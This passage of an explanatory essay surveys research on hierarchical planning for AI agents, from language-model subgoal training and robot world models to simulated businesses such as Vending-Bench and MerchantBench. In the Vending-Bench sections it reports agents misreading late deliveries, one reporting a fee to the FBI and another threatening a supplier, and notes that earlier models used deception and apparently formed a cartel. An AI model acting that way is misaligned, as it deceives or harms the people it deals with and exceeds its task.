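The actions earn separate credit. Suppose the prediction V_low is 55% once the agent has the subgoal, falls to 45% after a pointless trip to the fridge, and rises to 70% after the agent cleans the cup. The trip earns −0.10 and the cleaning +0.25. The decision to switch subgoals earns credit when V_high is greater than V_low for the old subgoal, which means a new subgoal looks more promising than continuing.

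Peng and colleagues also gave the written subgoals to agents they trained with three standard methods, PPO, GRPO and GiGPO. This separates the effect of writing subgoals from the effect of HiPER's two-level credit. All figures are success rates on ALFWorld for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

| Training | Without written subgoals | With written subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
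| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

Writing subgoals made the untrained model perform worse, perhaps because it could not reliably follow the format. Once the model was trained with PPO, writing subgoals added 13 points. HiPER builds on PPO, and its two-level credit assignment added another 14 points.

With a 7B model, HiPER outperformed GiGPO most on chores that involved finding and placing two objects, where it succeeded 95.5% of the time against GiGPO's 79.2%. On chores with one object, the gap was only about 2 points. A method that improves planning should help more on the two-object chores.

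In *HIPIF*, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026) also trained one model to manage its own subgoals, but their method shortens the record of the run as well. After every action, the model judges whether it has achieved the current subgoal. If it has, HIPIF replaces the detailed history of that subgoal with a brief note of the subgoal and its result, and the model sets the next subgoal.

HIPIF assigns reward by simple rules instead of using a critic. Every step in a run gets the same score for the final outcome, minus penalties for obvious mistakes. At the planning level, the model loses points for a subgoal that mentions an object not present in the environment, or for one that ends with a failed command in an otherwise successful run. At the execution level, it loses points for repeating an action that produces the same result. These rules take little compute and work well in ALFWorld, which returns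 "Nothing happens" when a command fails. They would be harder to apply where failure produces no message, such as when a supplier ignores an email.

With a 3B model, HIPIF scored 96.1% on ALFWorld and 64.8% on ScienceWorld. GiGPO scored 93.8% and 58.1%, and HiPER scored 88.3% and 42.6%. But Peng and colleagues had reported 95.3% for HiPER on ALFWorld with a model half the size, so small gaps between methods may depend on who runs the test.

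Removing both the subgoals and the shortened history lowered HIPIF's ScienceWorld score to 43.1%. Its ALFWorld score apparently fell to 73.9%, but that result is suspect because Diao and colleagues list the same scores on every type of chore for PPO and another method. With a 7B model, the ALFWorld score fell from 99.2% to 87.5%, which is a more credible comparison.

Instructions alone don't reliably produce these gains. HiAgent, which Mengkang Hu and colleagues published in 2025, prompts a model to set subgoals and summarise the finished ones, without any training. Hu and colleagues reported that it doubled the success rate on a set of long tasks, but Diao and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three benchmarks.

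| Model | Benchmark | ReAct | HiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ALFWorld | 48.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | ScienceWorld | 47.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ALFWorld | 60.3% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ScienceWorld | 54.7% | 42.8% |

A 3B model trained to use HiAgent's format scored 85.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 73.4% for one trained the same way without the format. A model seems to need training in setting subgoals and recognising when it has achieved them.

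### When several agents do worse than one

Dividing the work among agents creates new ways to fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined failed runs of several popular systems and identified 14 types of failure. Some agents withheld information that others needed or ignored what another agent told them, and some stopped before anyone checked the work.

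*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents, using the same tools and similar token budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a task that involved crafting objects in Minecraft, every type of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent.

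The difference makes sense given how the tasks divide. Several agents can research different parts of a company's finances at the same time. In the crafting task, each step uses up materials that a later step may need, so every agent has to know exactly what the others have done. The mug shop has both kinds of work, since subagents could safely compare suppliers in parallel but not spend from the same account.

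### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme example of dividing a task comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), in which Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into its 1,048,575 individual moves. Each model call received the current position and the previous move, and had to produce only the next move and the resulting position. Because no call saw the full history, earlier mistakes couldn't cause the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues had found.

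For each move, the system collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. It completed the whole puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model.

A simple calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree. The right answer then gains a lead of k votes first with this probability:

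1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.8% and k is 3, the system chooses the wrong move about 8 times in a billion, so it has a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. With one vote per move, it would have practically no chance. When k is 3, the system needs at least three votes for every move, or more than three million in total.

The researchers had planned the solution in advance. Their instructions contained a rule for solving the puzzle: move the smallest disk in a fixed direction on every other move, and make the only other legal move in between. The models never had to find a subgoal, so the run doesn't refute the strong bottleneck claim. It does show that execution errors need not limit the length of a task if people can divide it into tiny steps with a clear right answer.

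Much of the shop's work has no such answers. Three model calls can vote on whether an invoice adds up or how many mugs to order for March, but if they all overestimate demand for the same reason, voting won't correct the error.

### Better plans, shorter contexts or more computation

More computation explains the million-move run, but it doesn't explain all the gains from planning. Jung and Jung also tried a planner that compared many possible lists of subgoals. It used up to 42 model calls per task instead of one, yet its success rate was lower for all three models on all three benchmarks. The planner judged the lists without trying them, so it could choose a neat plan that lacked an essential step.

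Some useful plans are also very short. *Plan Before Search* (2026) trained an agent to list its questions before looking anything up. The plans took up 2.96% of all the tokens in the training runs, and 15.9% of the tokens the model wrote itself. The plans may also have led the agent to search more, which these percentages don't measure.

The evidence for shorter contexts is limited. On ALFWorld, HIPIF used an average of 16,600 input tokens per run, compared with 37,800 without subgoals and shortened histories. Nearly all of this saving came from finishing in 16.5 steps instead of 38, since both versions read about 1,000 tokens per step. Shorter histories may have helped the agent finish sooner, but the test removed them together with the subgoals, so it can't separate the two effects.

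It is also uncertain how much these methods help the strongest current models. Jung and Jung's subgoals added 14.9 points to Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ALFWorld but only 0.7 points, or one task out of 134, to GPT-4o's. On ScienceWorld, where it had more room to improve, GPT-4o gained 8.5 points, slightly more than Llama. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

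GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well behind the 2026 models in METR's measurements, and those newer models may already track subgoals without a special format. ALFWorld is now too easy to test this, because a trained 7B model completes 99% of its tasks.

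## Experiments with hierarchies that machines learn for themselves

The trained planners in ALFWorld wrote their subgoals in English, so people had already supplied the words and the ideas behind them. A robot that starts with camera images and motor commands doesn't have that help, so it has to learn which intermediate results are worth aiming for, how to reach each one and when to pursue it. These problems depend on one another. In Russell's example of standing up, the robot has no reason to practise standing until it has found standing useful, which it can't discover until it can stand. If a programmer supplies the subgoals, the robot only has to learn how to reach them and when to pursue them.

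### Options

Researchers often describe a learned high-level action as an option, a term that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined in a 1999 paper. An option has three parts:

- a set of states in which the agent may start it
- a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state while the option runs
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

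For the mug shop, the agent could start the option "restock" whenever it has fewer than 50 mugs and at least $200. Under the option's policy, the agent would request quotes and place an order. The option would end when the supplier confirms or the cash runs short.

If an option takes 150 tool calls on average, the upper level makes 60 choices in a quarter instead of 9,000. The agent still makes all 9,000 calls, but in short runs, each with its own goal.

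Options can also speed up learning. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning estimates the value of each decision from the estimate for the next one. After the first profitable quarter, only the last decision gets credit, and each further success extends the credit one decision back. Credit would take about 9,000 successful runs to reach the first tool call, but only 60 to reach the first option. Methods that pass credit back over many steps at once narrow this gap.

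The estimated value of choosing an option is:

R + γᵏ × V

Here R is the reward the agent earns during the option, k is the number of steps the option takes, V is the value of the state where the option ends, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999 and k = 150, the agent counts a V of 100 as about 86.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that a simple form of replanning, abandoning an option partway when another is worth more, leaves an agent no worse off, provided its estimates are right.

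### When every part is optimal but the whole is not

In 2000, Thomas Dietterich published MAXQ, a method in which a programmer defines a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns how to perform them. He distinguished between recursively optimal behavior, in which the agent performs each subtask as well as possible given how it performs the subtasks below it, and hierarchically optimal behavior, in which the agent gets the best overall result that the hierarchy allows.

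Suppose the goal of the "restock" subtask is to buy 200 mugs as cheaply as possible. One supplier charges $400 and delivers in four weeks, while another charges $460 and delivers in one. An agent pursuing only that goal picks the first supplier. If the shop then runs out of mugs and misses 50 sales at $3 profit each, it loses $150 in profit to save $60.

MAXQ divides the value of a subtask into what the agent earns while doing it and what it earns afterwards. If the shop would later take in $900 after the slow delivery and $1,050 after the fast one, the totals are $500 and $590. The slow supplier looks better only because the policy inside "restock" doesn't count earnings after the subtask ends.

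Dietterich accepted this weaker standard because it lets the agent reuse what it learns. In his main example, a simulated taxi learns once how to drive to a given place, and uses the same skill to fetch a passenger and to deliver one. A programmer can correct the restocking problem by adding a penalty for late delivery, but the programmer has to know how large to make it. A hierarchically optimal agent can also miss the best plan if the hierarchy leaves it out. For example, an agent whose only way to restock is to buy from suppliers will never sell a local potter's mugs on commission.

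### Why the levels are hard to train together

Two levels that learn together need a way to divide the credit or blame for the result. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton addressed this in 1992 with feudal reinforcement learning, in which managers set tasks for sub-managers. A manager rewards its sub-manager for doing what it asked, even if the request was a mistake. The lower level isn't penalized for bad subgoals, and the upper level learns from the overall result. On a maze, their system explored more efficiently than a flat learner. HiPER applies a similar idea to a language model by assigning credit separately to subgoals and actions.

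The upper level can still underrate a good subgoal because the lower level hasn't yet learned to reach it. Suppose the lower level reaches a subgoal in two of ten attempts early in training, and in nine of ten after more practice. The combined record shows 55% success, although the current rate is 90%, and by then the upper level may have stopped choosing the subgoal. HIRO, which Ofir Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, corrects for this by replacing each recorded subgoal with one that would make the current lower level likely to take the recorded actions.

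The hardest problem is finding useful subgoals. In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto looked for states that appeared repeatedly in successful runs but not in failed ones, such as doorways between rooms. This works only if the agent sometimes succeeds without subgoals. In 2017, Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup presented option-critic, which instead trains the options and the choice among them directly on the task's reward. Later researchers found that the options often shrank to a single step, or that one option handled the whole task. A flat policy can in principle earn as much reward as a hierarchical one, so training on reward alone does little to preserve the hierarchy.

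Director, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2022, learns its subgoals from camera images. It first learns a world model that turns each image into a compact internal state. Every eight steps, a manager picks one of these states as the subgoal, and a worker earns reward for getting close to it. Only the manager receives the task's own reward, along with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Director learned to guide a simulated four-legged robot through mazes using the robot's own camera, with a reward only for reaching the goal. However, its manager and worker learn policies for a particular task, so a new task requires more training.

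### LeCun's stacked world models

LeCun's proposal avoids training a policy for every task. The agent learns how the world responds to actions, then uses that knowledge to search for a plan whenever it gets a new goal. In a talk at ETH Zürich, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, explained how a single level works:

1. The agent turns its observations into an internal description of the current state.
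2. It proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state that would follow.
3. A cost function scores this state, with zero meaning that the agent has completed the task. Further costs can penalise harmful states along the way.
4. The agent changes the actions to lower the cost, and repeats the process.

The world model uses LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which encodes an earlier and a later image as lists of numbers and predicts the second list from the first. This lets the encoder leave out details that nobody could predict. LeCun gave the example of a camera that turns slowly across a lecture hall. The first half of the video doesn't show which seats are empty in the second half, so a model that has to predict every pixel will fail. Training also has to stop the encoder from giving every image the same numbers, which would make the predictions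 perfect but leave them with no information about the images.

A hierarchy stacks several such models. According to aadimnepal's notes in *Panel Discussion*, LeCun said at a 2026 workshop that how far ahead a model learns to predict determines its level of abstraction. Each level then needs only a few steps to cover its part of the plan, so prediction errors have less chance to build up.

Another panellist, Alessandro Lazaric, pointed out that "go to the airport" is a coherent step only if the lower levels can reliably handle whatever happens on the way. A good description of the world doesn't guarantee that they can. LeCun hoped that suitable levels would emerge from training, but acknowledged that researchers had done too little work on hierarchical models to give a clear answer.

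### A robot that moves a cup

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested a two-level version on a real robot arm. Researchers at Meta, NYU and two other institutions gave the system, HWM, a picture of the finished scene, such as a cup in a new place. HWM had learned from about 130 hours of recorded robot movements, without rewards or labels for particular tasks.

The upper world model predicts up to four seconds ahead. An encoder compresses all the motor commands between two moments into four numbers, which the researchers call a macro-action. The upper level tries 3,000 sequences of two macro-actions and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the 22 that end closest to the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 15 times. The state predicted after the first macro-action in the best sequence becomes the subgoal. The lower level searches for motor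 commands that reach it, the robot takes one step, and both levels plan again.

HWM largely avoids having to discover subgoals. During training, the researchers picked intermediate moments at random or at fixed intervals, without deciding which ones were important. The planner can choose any state that it predicts will lead towards the goal.

The researchers compared HWM with flat planners that used the same kind of lower-level model. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The step count is the number of steps between the start and the goal in a recorded run.

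| Task | Flat planner | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Mazes, medium distance | 84% | 95% |
| Mazes, longest distance | 44% | 83% |

The arm's task was short, so its length doesn't explain why the flat planner always failed. To move a cup, the gripper may first have to move away from its final position to fetch the cup. The flat planner scores actions by how close they bring the scene to the goal picture, so it moves the gripper straight to its final position without the cup. With an intermediate subgoal, the detour to fetch the cup improves the score.

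Each object had 50 trials, but these covered only ten arrangements, and repeated trials of an arrangement usually ended the same way. The 70% is therefore less certain than it would be with 50 independent trials, although chance can't plausibly explain the rise from zero.

The gain on the hardest mazes may also be smaller than the table shows. A separate comparison of model sizes lists what appears to be the same flat planner at 63% rather than 44%, which would reduce the gain from 39 points to 20. That comparison does show that making a flat model larger isn't enough. On the longest Push-T tasks, a flat model slightly larger than the whole two-level system succeeded only 15% of the time.

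HWM could also match or beat the flat planner with about a third of the planning computation on Push-T and a quarter in the maze results. The upper level looks far ahead in a few large steps, and the lower level searches only as far as the next subgoal. Predicting two seconds of robot movement takes up to 16 steps with the lower model but only one with the upper model, which is also more accurate that far ahead.

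### Supplying the subgoal by hand

The researchers also ran half of the test for a bottleneck by giving the flat planner a picture of the gripper where it should grasp the object, followed by the final goal. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box, so the lack of a good subgoal had been the main obstacle. Human plans helped the web agent far less because it had trouble clicking through the site.

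HWM also reached 80% with the hand-made subgoals. If that is the success rate of execution with a good plan, then under the toy model the success rate of HWM's own planning is 0.70/0.80 = 0.88 for the cup and 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for the box. For the cup, perfect subgoals would add 10 points and perfect execution about 18. For the box, perfect subgoals would add 20 points and perfect execution 15. The added level thus removed most of the planning problem, and planning and execution errors now matter about equally. The calculation is rough, because a picture of the right grasp also contains information about how to carry it out.

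The subgoals also had to be ones the lower level could reach. When the researchers let macro-actions contain more than four numbers, the upper level still produced sensible plans, but the robot had more trouble reaching the subgoals. With too few numbers, the upper level couldn't describe a workable plan. This is an example of Lazaric's objection, since a subgoal can be on the way to the goal and still be too hard for the lower level to reach.

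### When an extra level makes planning worse

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) tried to add a similar upper level to LeWorldModel, a compact JEPA world model. They left the original model unchanged and trained only the new level. The table shows success rates on Push-T with the best settings they found for each planner.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
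| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, unrestricted search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, search near recorded actions | – | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with a fixed list of subgoals | – | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The simple two-level planner did worse than the flat one at every distance. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced its subgoals with actual later states from recorded runs. Success at 50 steps rose from 38.7% to 73.3%, so the lower level could reach good subgoals, but the upper level was choosing bad ones.

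The researchers traced the bad choices to the search. The upper level looks for macro-actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, and some of these look good only because the model predicts their outcomes wrongly. In one test, they compared the model's predictions with the states in a recorded run. When the planner chose its own macro-actions, the predicted final state was about 20 times closer to the recorded one than when the model used the macro-actions from that run. But the first subgoal, which the lower level has to reach, was about four times further off, so the planner had found a predicted route to the goal that passed through unrealistic states.

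Yoshua Bengio described the same danger at the workshop. If a world model gives only a single prediction, an optimiser will find plans that look good because of the model's errors. He thinks the model should also estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, so that the agent can avoid unfamiliar states.

Caselli and colleagues instead kept the search close to macro-actions from the training data, which helped at both longer distances. At 50 steps, the agent did best when it made one list of subgoals at the start and never revised it, perhaps because constant replanning disrupted a good sequence. At 75 steps, the original list was less reliable and replanning worked better.

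They don't claim that their results show a general limit on hierarchy, and point out that HWM used a larger model on Push-T. HWM also restricts its search to the range of macro-actions that appeared in training, which may explain part of the difference. Some failures may be fixable without adding another level. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, note that planners like LeWorldModel's score a plan by its final state but execute only the first part before planning again. Scoring the state at the end of that first part was enough to repair performance on their Push-T task.

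### Levels that learn what to ignore

HWM describes the world in the same way at both levels. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, instead trained several levels together and let each develop its own description. A step at each higher level covers twice as much time as one at the level below.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant had to cross a maze. The ant's legs swing back and forth much faster than its position changes, so their pose is hard to predict far ahead. The higher levels gradually dropped the pose but kept the ant's position, although nobody had specified which was important. In another maze, they dropped the location of a distracting object that occasionally jumped to a random place.

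This makes it easier to judge progress. An agent that compares leg poses may overestimate its distance from a corner it has almost reached. The flat planner completed the ant maze 18% of the time, compared with 39% for two levels, 73% for three and 63% for four. Zhang and colleagues also built a three-level version that used one shared description, as HWM does, and it succeeded little more than half as often as H-JEPA. The flat planner succeeded 21% to 31% of the time when its distance to the goal was measured in one of the higher-level descriptions, so most of the gain required planning at several levels.

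The method is less general than this result suggests. On Push-T, two levels helped but three did badly, probably because the recorded runs were short and left the upper levels with too little training data. The levels discarded detail only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others, which didn't happen in the tests that involved moving objects by hand. With videos of real robots in many different rooms, the model at first learned to recognise the room and ignore the robot. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training it to work out which action connected two states. They compared its plans with recorded human-controlled movements, but didn't run them on a physical robot.

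### LeCun's forecast

LeCun made a prediction about such methods in an interview released on 15 May, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (Unsupervised Learning, 2026). Accounts of his timeline differ. According to an automatic summary, Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he expected a general method for training hierarchical models within a year, and demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months. According to a widely viewed post on X, he expected the method itself in 12 to 18 months. In reply, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the prediction wrong and said that LeCun was "back on the hype train", but did not explain why.

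LeCun still called hierarchical planning "completely open" in his ETH talk, the video of which is dated 1 June. Four months later, H-JEPA provided a way to train all the levels together, which is a substantial part of what he had predicted. To count as a general method, it would have to work on many more kinds of data and control real machines. Under either version of LeCun's forecast, the deadline is May 2027 at the earliest.

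### From robot arms to office work

The robot results contradict the strong claim that machines can't find subgoals for themselves. They are less informative about the mug shop, whose agent can learn high-level actions such as "restock" from text. At the workshop, Shirley Ho argued that language could teach a model the levels of its hierarchy, because people describe actions at many scales, from "walk forward one metre" to "walk to the other side of the room". LeCun replied that cats plan without language, but agreed that language is a useful shortcut for tasks people care enough to describe.

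HWM also planned on a much smaller scale. Its upper level looked at most four seconds ahead on the real robot and used up to five macro-actions on Push-T, while the shop's upper level might make 60 choices over three months. The robot models learned from many hours of recordings in which each action had a visible result. A shop may restock only three times a quarter, and much of what affects the outcome, such as a supplier's finances, never appears in its records.

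The tendency to choose plans because of forecasting errors probably does carry over. Suppose the shop agent compares 20 equally good pricing plans, and its profit forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $200. On average, the plan with the highest forecast will earn about $370 less than predicted. Comparing more plans increases this gap unless the forecasts also improve. The agent could reduce the risk by staying close to prices it has already tried, much as Caselli and colleagues kept their planner close to recorded actions.

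It is also unclear how well a language model can predict the results of its own actions. At the workshop, LeCun doubted that current models have a world model of computer code that they could use for planning. Bengio was more optimistic, because text contains so many descriptions of what happens when someone takes a given action. For office work, the answer depends on whether such general knowledge lets an agent predict what a particular supplier or customer will do.

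## Simulated businesses run by AI agents

Runs in ALFWorld last a few dozen actions, and the robot arm planned a few seconds ahead, but the mug shop has to make money for three months. Researchers can study work of that length in a simulated business, where a program generates the customers' purchases and the suppliers' replies. The agent's only goal is to have as much money as possible at the end, and it has to choose its own subgoals.

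The agent makes thousands of decisions, and many have delayed effects. If it orders stock on Monday, it has less cash on Tuesday, a fuller shelf on Friday and more revenue over the next two weeks. When sales fall, the cause may be a price it set yesterday or a product it chose a month ago.

### A vending machine and $500

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that also lets AI agents run physical shops. The agent starts with one vending machine and $500 in cash, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for products and wholesalers, then orders by email. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and the goods arrive a few days later. A subagent stands in for a person at the machine, stocking the shelves, setting prices and collecting the cash.

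Every product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales fall when the price rises. Sales also depend on the weather, the day of the week, the month and the variety of products in the machine. The agent doesn't receive these numbers, so it has to work out from its own results what sells.

Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history as input, but it can save notes and search them later.

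Backlund and Petersson kept each of these steps simple so that they could test long-run coherence, which means keeping actions consistent with one goal and one view of the situation over a long run.

### Orders that had not arrived

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed, and in its worst run Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476.

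The collapse usually began when the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. On the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email, the agent told the subagent to stock the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the subagent reported an error. The agent only had to check again in the evening, but many agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

In one run, Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closed. When the $2 fee was still charged, it reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked the inventory only once, before they came. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

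The agent's first mistake in such runs was a false belief about the state of the business. Its subgoal of stocking the machine was sensible. The runs failed because the agent didn't replan after a late delivery, but treated it as a catastrophe and abandoned the original goal. Self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues found in their adding task, may have made this worse, since an agent whose history is full of alarmed messages may keep writing them. Backlund and Petersson didn't test that explanation.

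Vending-Bench tested whether agents failed because their context had filled up. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its context reached the limit, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also performed worse with a larger context than a smaller one. Nine averages are little data, but they make it unlikely that a full context was the main cause, though forgetting could still have contributed.

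### Scores on Vending-Bench 2

In November 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, a harder version in which each run lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may fail, and customers may demand refunds. Agents are scored only on their final bank balance, so a good agent has to run down its stock in the final weeks. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

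The first two balances below come from Inc., a business magazine. The others come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and its September 2026 post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

| Model | Average balance after one year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
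| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

On average, GPT-6 Astra earned nearly three times as much as Gemini 3 Pro. Smaller differences mean little, because each average covers only five or six runs. For instance, Opus 5 averaged $245 more than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of more than $1,000 for both.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn $63,000. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, uses this figure as a rough human standard, though no person has earned that much in the simulation. Andon Labs based the estimate on the most profitable product that models had found in its first runs, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumed that a good player could get the supplier to halve the price and could use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine. The player would then make a profit of about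 $206 a day for the rest of the year. An agent could therefore plan well all year and still fall far short of $63,000 because it bargained badly.

### Coherence and business skill

Andon Labs thinks the best models no longer struggle with coherence. In describing Opus 4.6's success, it pointed instead to negotiation, pricing and the choice of suppliers.

These skills can have a large effect on profit. Suppose an agent sells $100 worth of goods a day, and pays $60 for the goods and the $2 fee. It makes $38 a day, or $13,870 a year. If it persuades its supplier to halve the price, it makes $68 a day, or $24,820 a year. Its profit rises by 79%, even though its goal and subgoals are the same and it makes no fewer mistakes.

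Some of the models' losses fit this explanation. According to Andon Labs' notes, quoted in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 bought cans of soda for $2.40 each and energy drinks for $6. It also paid one supplier before agreeing on what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. An agent can make both mistakes while still keeping track of its goal.

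Newer models have also sometimes done worse than older ones. In a conference talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that Opus 4.8 scored so far below Opus 4.7 that his team first suspected a fault in the test. He then found an explanation in a document from Anthropic, which makes both models. The company wrote that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, a model can get worse at trading while it improves at other things.

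A second possible explanation is that honesty cost Opus 4.8 money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of the deception that earlier Claude models had used to win. The balance alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a later vending simulation, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

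An agent's final balance depends on at least three abilities: continuing to pursue the goal, choosing good subgoals and knowing the trade. The early collapses in Vending-Bench were clear failures to keep pursuing the goal. Once agents stay in business all year, researchers can't tell from the final balance alone whether an agent chose the wrong products or paid too much for the right ones.

### A year of running an online shop

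*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) records much more of what happens during a run. Its agents manage an online shop for 365 simulated days. The catalogue contains 98,843 real products from the Chinese wholesale site 1688, along with each product's actual demand over a year.

The shop holds no stock. When a customer places an order, the shop pays the wholesaler immediately but doesn't receive the customer's money until some time after delivery. A shop that grows quickly can therefore run out of cash even if every order is profitable. Refunds and bad reviews also come late, and the agent has to trace them back to a product it may have listed weeks earlier.

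The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. It can list up to 50 products at a time and may act twice a day. Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses. One harness, ReAct, provides little more than the shop's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, adds tools for planning, memory, writing code and saving reusable skills.

For comparison, three people with no experience of selling online ran the same shop. A simple program with fixed rules also ran it. Every day, the program removed inactive products and those with supplier problems, and filled the empty places from a market report. The table shows some of the averages. Each operator had two turns a day, and the last column gives the share it used in its least active 30 days.

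| Operator | Final assets, in yuan | Orders | Profit margin | Turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Fixed rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% |

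The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, ended with 27.3% of what the people had. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be luck, because its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 33,000 yuan. The people's lead is too large to be luck, even though only three people took part.

The people made nearly five times as many sales as Qwen, though their profit margin was lower and their average order was about the same size. Both kept almost 50 products on offer, so the people must have offered products that sold faster, or priced them to sell faster.

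Pricing probably explains some of the difference. In Hermes, GPT-5.6 Sol priced its first 50 products with a formula that added 70% or 6 yuan to the product cost, whichever was higher, then rounded up to a price ending in 0.9. This guaranteed a good margin on every order, but lower prices might have brought in more total profit.

The people also followed the seasons more closely than the models did. In June, their average listing was in greater demand than 56% of the catalogue, and by December and January the figure was above 80%. The models' choices improved less, or less consistently. The models' training data surely included the fact that hot water bottles sell in winter, so their weakness was more likely in using that fact to set a new subgoal, such as having winter products on sale by November.

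### Busy agents and idle agents

Shi and colleagues distinguish operational coherence from strategic coherence. An agent loses operational coherence when it gradually stops acting or no longer follows up on earlier decisions. It loses strategic coherence when it stays active but drifts from its goal or sticks to a policy that isn't working.

GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct stayed active almost all year. It made 7,257 tool calls, close to the people's 8,311, but sold about a tenth as many orders. The fixed rules ran every day and earned even less. Persistence is therefore not enough, and Andon Labs' view seems right for this model, because its choices were poor.

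Other models still failed to keep pursuing the goal, even though they had feasible ways to make money. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Qwen3.7-Max once mistook day 285 for the end of the year because of a faulty memory, and stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days left.

A case involving Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to classify. The agent came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and it cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Demand for each product in the simulation is independent, so every removal only lost sales. Although the agent started with a wrong idea about the trade, it had almost nine months of falling sales opportunities in which to notice and replan. Saved notes can prolong such errors, because the agent rereads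 its mistaken conclusion and treats it as established.

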